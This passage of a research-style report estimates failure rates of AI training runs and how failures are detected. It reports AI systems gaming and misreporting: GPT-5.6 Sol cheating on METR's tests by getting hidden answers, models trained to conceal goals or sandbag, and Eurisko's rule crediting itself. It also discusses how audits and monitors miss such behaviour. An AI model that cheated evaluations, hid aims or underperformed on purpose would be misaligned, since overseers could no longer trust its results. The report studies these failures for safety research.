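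Repeating the training matters because the same recipe can produce quite different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five versions of a small model that differed only in their seeds had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger spread when they trained ten models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt meant to contain the effect. The prompt failed in one model. When the other nine were given the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some identified as Hitler 90% of the time and others never did.

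Asking one model more questions can't remove this variation. If B is the variance between runs and W is the variance from a limited set of questions, then

variance of the average = B/m + W/(mk)

for m runs, each tested with k times the original number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in a different setting, found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as variation from sampling. Taking B = 2 and W = 1, a single run has a variance of 3. Ten times as many questions reduces it only to 2.1, while ten runs reduce it to 0.3.

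Measuring how often rare failures happen takes many more runs. If none of n independent runs produces a misaligned model, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For five runs, about the number per setting in *Shallow Beliefs*, this limit is 45%. It falls to 5% after 59 such runs and to 1% after 299. At half an hour per run, as in Anthropic's repair study, 299 runs would use about 150 GPU-hours, but a realistic post-training recipe takes far longer, and nobody could repeat a frontier model's training that many times.

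Hundreds of runs of one recipe would also share the same data and scoring program. Nearly all of them might go wrong if the scoring program had a serious loophole, and perhaps none would otherwise. The study would therefore need to run recipes from many developers several times each, including recipes that nobody suspected of being faulty.

A base-rate study would also need a better measure than a single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that such a rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour. The paper measures eight behaviours separately, compares each model with the original and with models trained on harmless data, and tests ability on its own. A base-rate study could do the same and add questions that resemble the training data, to detect the kind of misalignment Dubiński's team found.

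## Tests of how well each failure is detected

Even a well-designed study would count only the failures its tests could find. A training run that diverges is hard to miss, but a bug that only slows learning, or an unintended goal that affects only a few conversations, can pass every routine check. The known failures may therefore misrepresent how common each kind is.

### What the loss curve misses

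During pretraining, engineers mainly watch the loss and the size of the gradient (its L2 norm). Both tend to jump when training becomes unstable. Software also checks for invalid numbers, such as infinity. These checks detect divergence well but reveal little about whether the model is learning what it should.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training before a long run. In September and October 2026 the system found 61 faults across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without raising an error. At least 16 of the silent faults were in runs that had passed the system's own checks for stable training.

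One fault scrambled part of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b during loading. The run started with a loss of 17.08, when a correct load gives 1.48. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would give about 12.2, so the damaged model was worse than chance. But the loss then fell steadily, and the stability checks didn't test how high it was. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss could have caught the fault before the first update.

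The overall size of the gradient can hide an error because it combines billions of numbers into one. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a bug made the gradient of one small group of parameters eight times too large. Suppose that group normally contributes 0.01% of the sum of squares. The bug multiplies its contribution by 64, which adds 0.63% to the sum and about 0.3% to the overall size, too little to notice on a graph.

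Checks for invalid numbers work best when engineers insert invalid values on purpose. Amazon's system fills every parameter with an invalid value before it loads a model, so the check finds any parameter that the software fails to load. These checks miss wrong values that are still valid numbers, which silent data corruption often produces.

Bugs that only slow learning are even harder to detect, because the loss curve keeps its normal shape. On the invented curve used earlier to explain forecasts, a bug that wasted half of the computing would raise the final loss from about 1.626 to about 1.640, an increase of less than 1%. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often treat a gap of a few percent as acceptable. In its example, a faulty run needed 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, before its loss was 3% above that of a correct run. The gap was visible only by comparison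 with the correct run, which a team making its first attempt at a new scale doesn't have.

The 61 faults don't give a failure rate. Amazon's team was looking for faults rather than sampling ordinary runs, and it tested further training of released models rather than pretraining from scratch. The count also excludes silent faults that the team's checks missed.

### Comparing a run with a trusted one

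A team can still compare a small part of its run with a trusted version. TTrace runs one training step on the full system and the same step on a single GPU, where the code is simpler and less likely to be wrong. Both start from the same parameters and data. TTrace then compares the numbers that pass between the parts of the model, which also helps locate the bug.

Two correct versions of a training program never agree exactly, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. To measure how much disagreement is normal, TTrace runs the single-GPU version twice, changing the inputs the second time by about one rounding error. A much larger gap between the single-GPU and multi-GPU versions suggests a bug. Jiang and colleagues used this method to detect 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software.

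Amazon's version measures the relative error in the gradient of each group of parameters,

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the gradient from the full system, g_ref is the trusted one, and the double bars stand for overall size. A gradient eight times too large gives s = 7. The group fails if s is more than four times the error that rounding and random variation normally cause. In steps without a known fault, the error reached at most 3.44 times that normal level. In faulty steps that failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times. The margin around four is therefore fairly narrow, and the second figure leaves out any faults that were too small to fail.

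Part-by-part comparisons like these were the first to reveal 29 of Amazon's 32 silent faults, while checks on whole runs were the first to reveal only one.

TrainCheck learns rules that hold throughout correct training runs, then checks new runs for violations. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on tests for PyTorch models, reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the detection rate is about 70% to 97%, and it applies only to errors like those 20.

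A short comparison with a trusted version misses faults in code that both versions share. Like small trial runs, a one-step comparison also misses faults that appear only at full size or late in training, and a test can't detect a defective chip in a machine it didn't run on.

### Whether a model is weaker than it should be

To recognise an incompetent outcome, developers need to know how good the model should have been. One standard is the forecast loss, but small errors in the trial runs can distort it. On the invented curve, a mistake of 0.02 in one trial run moved the forecast by about 0.045, more than three times the effect of wasting half the computing. Comparing the model with the forecast can therefore reveal a serious shortfall but may well miss a smaller one that still matters.

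Developers also give the model held-out tasks, which they keep out of the training data. The number of questions matters. If two equally good models each get about half of 500 questions right, chance alone can easily separate their scores by six percentage points. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1.4 points. (These figures treat the two results as independent. Comparing the models question by question usually gives a smaller margin.)

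Hugging Face detected SmolLM3's random-seed bug by testing the model on held-out tasks and comparing the results with those of a smaller predecessor's checkpoints from the same stage of training. It advises other teams to start such tests early and to ask the developers of a comparison model for its intermediate checkpoints. For first attempts, comparison with a smaller predecessor can show that the new model is no better than the old one, but not that it has gained only half as much as it should have.

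### Behavioural tests for misalignment

Misalignment has no equivalent of the loss, so developers have to think of things the model might do wrong, create situations in which it could do them, and judge the results.

Judging can be reliable when the misbehaviour is familiar and not hidden. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had AI models from three companies review the logs of five runs in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation. The models flagged the gaming in all 15 reviews. They flagged nothing in 120 reviews of 40 runs from the main experiment. But the models' instructions described the kinds of cheating that the researchers had found in those five runs, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the models would detect unfamiliar kinds.

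A handful of tests can miss fairly common behaviour. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeatedly ran AI agents on business tasks and counted how often they did damage. On several tasks the agents did no damage in eight runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 37%. On one task the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who made eight runs would see no damage about a third of the time, and one who made a single run would miss it seven times out of eight.

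Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave this as one reason to doubt the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

### Audits of models with hidden aims

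An audit is a more open-ended search, in which the auditors don't know what the fault is or, in some cases, whether there is one. Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a fault and keeping it secret from the auditors.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high rewards and conceal that objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study also introduced a technique that later audits have used, in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of a reply. That message may reveal something the model has learned not to say in its own replies.

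All four teams examined the same model, so three out of four is a share of teams rather than of misaligned models. With only four teams, the 95% interval runs from 30% to 95%.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling findings from many attempts raised this to 42%. A different agent found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in other models.

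AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and has been trained not to admit it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The table gives some of the results.

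| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to favour honesty | 22.3% |

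The averages conceal big differences between behaviours. The agent identified models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's reports, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 audits with the reports, compared with 60 without them. When it had the reports, the agent tended to follow up Petri's suggestions and explore less on its own.

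How the researchers had trained a model mattered just as much. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which type most resembles a future misaligned model, and that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. But the agent ran on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger auditor might do better.

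Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors would wrongly accuse a harmless one. Two smaller tests included harmless models and had very different results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and cleared both harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) described a blind test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which evaluators looked for models that hid their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five with more methods, and their errors included flagging harmless models.

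The saboteurs made no effort to hide, which probably explains much of the difference. Both tests are also very small, and catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

In an assessment published by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the author was unsure whether current methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. The audit results are consistent with that doubt.

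### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal an aim that doesn't show in its answers. Besides the sparse autoencoders described earlier, auditors can use activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activity in words.

Tools that examine a model's internals have helped in some audits. One type of AuditBench model was hostile to AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the auditing agent detected the hostility in one of 16 audits by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the tools that only prompt the model did slightly better, with 15 detections each.

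Inspection tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across all models of the easiest type, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the hardest type. Part of the problem is that the agent has to interpret the evidence. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and never tested for the fake solutions.

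A tool that puts its findings into words could reduce this problem. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that gets a model to report the behaviours it has learned, and claims the best results of any method on AuditBench. The test models still had planted behaviours, so it is unknown how well the method works on misalignment that arises by accident.

### How cheating obscured GPT-5.6 Sol's ability

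Misbehaviour can also make it hard to tell whether a model is weak. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

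| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The same set of attempts can give different time horizons depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheated attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it could be shorter than these tasks, longer, or the same length.

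No scoring rule can recover what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed every time, while counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

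METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. That seems reasonable, though some of those scores came from OpenAI, and other tests have the same weakness if their operators don't look for cheating. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

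METR was somewhat reassured by the cheating because the model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared. This suggested that more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. If future models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because it couldn't easily tell whether they were behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. A fall in detected misalignment therefore doesn't show that models have improved unless the detection rate is known.

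### How many misaligned models pass

Suppose that 20% of models are misaligned, and that tests catch 75% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are misaligned. The tests catch 150 of them and miss 50. They also flag 80 of the 800 other models and pass 720. In total, 770 models pass, and 50 of them, or about 6.5%, are misaligned.

In terms of odds,

odds after passing = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f),

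where d is the share of misaligned models that the tests catch and f is the share of other models that they wrongly flag. Here passing cuts the odds from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 14. The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time.

| Misaligned before testing | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Misaligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 75% | 10% | 1.4% |
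| 50% | 75% | 10% | 21.7% |
| 20% | 95% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 35.5% | 10% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 22% | 10% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 75% | 50% | 11.1% |

The 75% is an assumption, and it only coincidentally matches the success rate in the 2025 audit, where three of the four teams succeeded. If tests caught only 35.5% of misaligned models, as the AuditBench agent did through conversation alone, the share of misaligned models would fall only from 20% overall to about 15% among those that passed. At the agent's detection rate for the hardest models, passing would barely lower the share.

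More false alarms raise the final percentage without letting any more misaligned models through. They simply remove good models from the group that passes.

The calculation assumes that developers test each model once, but in practice they will usually change a model that fails and test it again. Suppose the changes never fix anything and each result is independent of the last. If each model gets up to three tests, about 116 of the 200 misaligned models would eventually pass, along with nearly all the others, and 12.6% of the models that passed would be misaligned. Repairs often work, but if they don't, each new attempt brings that share closer to the original 20%.

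The same figures can also be used in reverse, to estimate how common misalignment is from the share of models that fail. In the example, tests flag 230 out of 1,000, so

misaligned share = (0.23 − f)/(d − f) = 0.13/0.65 = 20%.

The same 230 flags imply a misaligned share of 32.5% if the tests catch 50% of misaligned models, and about 15% if they catch 95%. A developer that published every test result would still leave this much uncertainty unless it also measured the accuracy of its tests.

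### When developers noticed

The time at which a developer notices a failure affects how much it costs. The table compares some of the cases already described.

| Case | Form | When the developer noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, run 11 | Broken | Within a few hundred steps | Unstable training |
| 20B model, Argonne | Broken | During the run | Scores that stayed at the level of guessing |
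| SmolLM3, first run | Broken, looked weak | During the run, about a trillion tokens in | Scores below those of a smaller model |
| GPT-4.5, torch.sum bug | Broken | During the run | Occasional crashes |
| GPT-4.5, reported missed target | Weak | After a first round of training | Internal tests |
| Claude Opus 4, early versions | Misaligned | During post-training | Behavioural tests |
| GPT-2, sign error | Misaligned | After the run | The model's output |
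| GPT-6.1 Astra | Misaligned | After training, before release | Internal tests |
| GPT-4o update | Misaligned | After release | Flattering replies to users |

All four broken runs showed signs of failure during training, but three of the four misaligned models showed them only afterwards. One reason is that the loss and simple test scores are available throughout a run, whereas many behavioural tests only work on a model that can already hold a conversation or carry out a task.

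Detecting a broken pretraining run early mostly saves computing. If a team finds the fault a tenth of the way through and starts again, the project uses 1.1 runs' worth of computing. If the team finds it at the end, it either uses two runs' worth or keeps the defective model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's data-filter bug. A misaligned model may need only new post-training, but after release, late detection also exposes users to its behaviour.

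After noticing a fault, engineers still have to find its cause. Wen and colleagues note that on the commercial cloud platform behind the 428 failure reports discussed earlier, engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a reported failure, and about two in five diagnoses took longer than a day. Small tests can shorten diagnosis. When an eight-machine run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory, Amazon's team reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes and traced it to a single operation.

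The table can't include failures that nobody has noticed. These are probably more often misaligned models than broken ones, since developers have less reason to recheck a model that works.

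## The record of early ambitious AI projects

Large training runs have a short history, but people have been building ambitious AI systems since the 1950s, and most of the famous ones fell short of their makers' hopes. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts an exchange between the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge and a colleague. When Wooldridge said he planned to tell the story of AI through its failed ideas, she replied that it would be a very long book.

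Seven projects, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the big government programmes of the 1980s, show several ways an ambitious first system can fail. They can't show how often such systems fail, because they are well-known cases rather than a representative sample.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. It was one of the first machines that learned from examples. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and answers yes if the total is above zero:

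answer = yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, otherwise no.

The New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious one day. The perceptrons of the time could learn to tell simple patterns apart. When a perceptron gave a wrong answer, training moved its weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Some patterns were beyond them however long they trained. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. With both at 0, the total is b, so b must be zero or less. With one at 1, the totals are w₁ + b and w₂ + b. Both must be above zero, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. With both at 1, the total is

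w₁ + w₂ + b = (w₁ + w₂ + 2b) − b.

The part in brackets is above zero, and subtracting b can't reduce it, because b is zero or less. The perceptron therefore outputs yes when it should output no, whatever the weights. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher who had once experimented with neural networks, co-wrote a 1969 book that described limits of this kind.

A second layer removes this limit. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another that both are, and a third can turn on only when the first is on and the second is off. At the time, researchers had no good general way to train several layers, and by the late 1960s most of the field had turned against neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was treated as settled then and reopened twenty years later. He argues that evidence alone never settles such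 a dispute, and that the winning side looks technically superior partly because it has won.

The perceptron was an incompetent outcome, since it worked as designed but could do far less than people hoped. The approach behind it did not fail, because today's large models are neural networks with many layers. But someone judging AI projects in 1975 would probably have called the whole approach a dead end.

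### The General Problem Solver

Minsky's allies preferred programs that manipulate symbols by rules. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised the Logic Theorist, which searched a tree of possible steps for a proof and used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it did startlingly well on theorems from a logic textbook. The program's successor, the General Problem Solver, extended the same techniques to other kinds of problems, with disappointing results.

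Such trees are hard to search because they grow so fast. If every step offers ten choices, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, and a computer that checks a million sequences a second can check them all in a tenth of a second. There are 10¹⁵ sequences of 15 steps, which would take the same computer about 32 years. Heuristics that leave only three choices at each step cut the 15-step search to 14 seconds, but a 30-step search would still take more than six years. Good heuristics also tend to be specific to one kind of problem, so a general program has fewer to rely on. Mathematicians later showed that many of the problems AI researchers had chosen belong to classes for which no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

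In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations within "much less than 25 years". By that standard, the General Problem Solver clearly failed because it was not capable enough. The Logic Theorist achieved its immediate goal of proving textbook theorems.

### Machine translation

The US government also paid for early work on machine translation, much of it on translating Russian. The programs relied mainly on dictionaries and grammar rules, and often couldn't tell which meaning of a word was intended. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a child's toy box that "was in the pen". A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen, and dictionaries don't include that information.

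In 1966 ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for machine translation then largely stopped.

This too was an incompetent outcome, though the verdict was partly economic. The programs produced translations, but people had to correct them, and hiring human translators cost less. Machine translation later became good enough for very wide use, through methods very different from those of the 1960s.

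### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which he built at Stanford University, had a more complicated result than the others. It grew out of AM, his earlier program that looked for new mathematical ideas by making small changes to the short pieces of code that defined known ones. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that AM eventually stopped finding new ideas because it couldn't invent new heuristics for the areas it had opened up. Lenat therefore tried the same method on the heuristics themselves, but the changes almost always produced useless rules.

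Lenat concluded that AM had succeeded because it was written in Lisp, an advantage he hadn't appreciated. Lisp is a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often gave another sensible one. It had no such ties to heuristics, so Lenat designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts. Small changes to a heuristic then usually gave meaningful results.

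AM's success was misleading, as small training runs can be when they work only because they happen to avoid a problem that appears at full size. In the report's terms, Eurisko's first approach was abandoned, and the redesigned version worked.

Lenat's program Eurisko won a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and Eurisko tested fleets against each other in simulation. The organisers changed the rules after its win, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. According to a history by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, Lenat also steered the program by checking it in the mornings, removing errors and poor heuristics, and sometimes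 adding new ones.

Lenat hoped that Eurisko would usefully rewrite its own control code, but this part of the project failed because every attempt caused bugs.

### The rule that took the credit

Eurisko gave each concept a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. A weapon's score reflected its performance in simulated battles. The energy gun's score fell from 500 to 100 after the program found that enough armour made ships immune to it. Each concept also had a label naming its creator. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* says that these labels all read "Lenat" at first, and that the names of heuristics gradually replaced his.

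One of the first heuristics Eurisko created quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't at first see why it was so good. It turned out that when other heuristics made valuable discoveries, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule gains 10 points for each valuable discovery that bears its name. If the program makes 50 such discoveries and the rule is responsible for one, it should gain 10 points. If it adds its name to all 50, it gains 500 points, even though the program has made no additional discoveries.

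Eurisko produced a small case of reward hacking, which required no intention to deceive. The program made many variations of its rules and favoured those with high scores, so a variation that inflated its own score was likely to spread. Reinforcement learning can favour a loophole for much the same reason.

The cheating was also hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could alter its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small section that the rules couldn't change.

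Still, the Eurisko case is weak evidence about modern models. The rule exploited one record-keeping field inside a program whose workings Lenat could read, and he found the rule by watching what it did. Nobody can yet read a large neural network that way. Eurisko as a whole also wasn't a capable but misaligned system, since the fleets it designed were what Lenat wanted.

### Cyc, the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

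Lenat's next project, Cyc, began in 1984. He thought that programs such as Eurisko lacked common sense, and set out to supply it by having people write down everyday facts and rules in a formal language. He expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it would learn the rest by reading. Decades later it held millions of entries and had some commercial uses, but it had never reached the point of learning mostly on its own.

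In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but few people outside it used them, partly because ordinary processors were improving so quickly. It did not meet its goals for language and reasoning.

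The US Strategic Computing Initiative followed in 1983, run by the military research agency DARPA. It spent about a billion dollars over a decade. Its planned showpieces were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle followed roads slowly in demonstrations, but changes in light and shadow could confuse it. DARPA ended that part of the programme long before the vehicle was fit for military use.

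The two government programmes are hard to classify because each combined many projects, some of which did what their designers wanted. Judged by their headline goals, both programmes count as incompetent outcomes.

| Project | Main goal | What the first systems did | Form of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | A machine that learns to perceive | Told simple patterns apart | Incompetent |
| General Problem Solver | One method for many kinds of problem | Solved small, tidy problems | Incompetent |
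| Machine translation to 1966 | Useful, cheap translation | Produced drafts that people had to correct | Incompetent |
| Eurisko | Discovering new heuristics | Won two tournaments with human help | Partial success, with one broken part and one case of reward hacking |
| Cyc | Common sense, then learning by reading | Stored millions of handwritten entries | Incompetent |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason and converse | Ran logic programs in parallel | Incompetent |
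| Strategic Computing | Military systems, including a self-driving vehicle | Followed roads slowly in demonstrations | Incompetent |

### Why lack of ability dominates

Six of the seven projects failed mainly because their systems lacked ability, which suggests that an ambitious first attempt usually produces a weak system. But a system needs some ability before it can do something harmful that its makers didn't intend. A translation program that confuses two meanings of "pen" can't pursue a goal of its own, so it can't be misaligned in any interesting way.

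Of the seven projects, only the perceptron and Eurisko clearly centred on a system that changed itself in response to a score, as a modern model does in training. One of those two produced a case of reward hacking. Two systems are too few to estimate a rate from, but one out of two gives a very different impression from one out of seven.

Broken outcomes are probably missing from the record because histories describe the version that finally worked. Programmers in the 1960s must have had plenty of versions that crashed or gave nonsense, but they could fix the code and run it again with little effort. A modern developer that finds a bug halfway through a large run has a much bigger decision to make about whether to start again.

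The table also mixes first attempts with later ones. The General Problem Solver came after the Logic Theorist, and Eurisko came after AM. Both earlier programs had done well on a narrower task, and both teams then found that the method didn't transfer to broader ones. This is perhaps the most useful pattern in the record, because a developer that scales up a successful small model is similarly relying on its method to keep working.

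### Estimating success from a run of failures

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses this history to estimate how likely researchers are to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a given year. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson deliberately ignores how good current systems are and uses little more than the fact that people have been trying since 1956 and had not succeeded when he wrote.

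A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a first estimate of the chance of AGI. Someone who knows nothing about an event imagines having already seen one success and one failure, then adds the real results. After 64 years of failure, that makes one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which anyone familiar with ambitious research would have found absurd in 1956.

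Davidson's solution is to imagine more failures at the start. If the chance of success on the first trial is p, one imaginary success comes with enough imaginary failures to make 1/p trials in all. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is

1/(1/p + n).

His preferred value for p is about 1/300. After 65 failures, which is the number of calendar years from 1956 to 2020, the chance is 1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, or about 0.27%. (Davidson himself counts 64 years. It is a coincidence that the answer looks like one day in a year.)

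The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(1/p + n + m − 1).

With 64 failures and 16 years left, this gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. The table shows how much this probability changes with p.

| First-trial probability | After 65 failures | AGI by 2036, from 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1/115 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/165 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/365 | 4.2% |
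| 1/1,000 | 1/1,065 | 1.5% |

If the initial estimate of the yearly chance of success, p, is 1/300, then 65 years of failure lower that estimate by only 18%, because such a low p already implies that early success is unlikely. The answer therefore depends mostly on p, which the history of AI doesn't provide.

Davidson estimates p by comparing AGI with other things people have attempted. He considers technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build the most relevant comparison. His supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists advances such as the periodic table, antibiotics and powered flight, which took 78 years on average. All of them succeeded, because he picked them with hindsight. He corrects for this by dividing his estimate by three, and acknowledges that he would have preferred data on how often such fields reach their goals.

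He favours a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for p, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his individual estimates by a factor of three or more. He also tried counting researchers' working years, or increases in the computing used for the largest systems, instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so these versions gave estimates two to four times as high.

### Why a year is not a training run

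Davidson usually treats each calendar year of research by the whole field as one trial, and a year without AGI counts as a failure. For example, 2020 counts as a failure even though OpenAI published GPT-3 that year and its training run finished as planned. The figure of 1/365 therefore doesn't mean that a developer's next training run has a 99.7% chance of failing.

The method can be adapted to training runs, where successes happen too. With one imaginary success, the expected chance of success is

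(1 + successes)/(1/p + trials).

Before any data, Laplace's rule puts the probability that a team doesn't abandon its first attempt at one half. The training logs include ten first attempts, six of which the teams didn't abandon, so the rule gives 7/12, or 58%. This is close to the raw rate of 60%, and any bias in the choice of those ten runs affects both figures.

Davidson warned in 2021 that his approach's near-term estimates were probably too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Systems have improved so much since that the evidence he left out may now suggest that the estimates are too low.

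### The claim that 80% of AI projects fail

The most quoted failure rate for AI comes from *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's newsletter about the report says that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for IT projects without AI.

RAND repeated other people's estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, and didn't measure the rate itself. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly attributes the figure to research that RAND cited. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents it as RAND's own finding, and compares AI projects with technology startups instead of IT projects. This changes the meaning of the comparison, because a startup can fail by running out of money.

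RAND itself interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience building AI or machine-learning models. They named five main causes of failure, including managers who misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem, and organisations that lacked the data to train a useful model. Such interviews are a good way to learn why projects fail, but they can't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the projects these people had worked on or how many had succeeded.

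Business AI projects are also a poor guide to large training runs. A retailer that wants to predict demand may use an existing model or train a small one, and the project can fail because the sales records are messy or the staff ignore the predictions. A frontier developer has specialists, enormous amounts of data and a clear reason to want the model, but it has problems that most businesses never face, such as instability across thousands of GPUs.

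If the comparison with ordinary IT projects is right, around 40% of them fail too. Much of the 80% failure rate for AI projects may therefore reflect how hard it is for organisations to introduce any new software.

### Choosing what to compare with

The failure rate for a first attempt could be nearly 100% based on the famous early projects, 80% based on business AI projects, or 40% based on the training logs. Choosing which set of past cases to use, known as the reference class, is often the most important decision in a forecast. Averaging the three figures wouldn't help because they measure different events. The early projects missed a grand ambition, the business projects didn't deliver what an organisation wanted, and the developers in the logs discarded a run.

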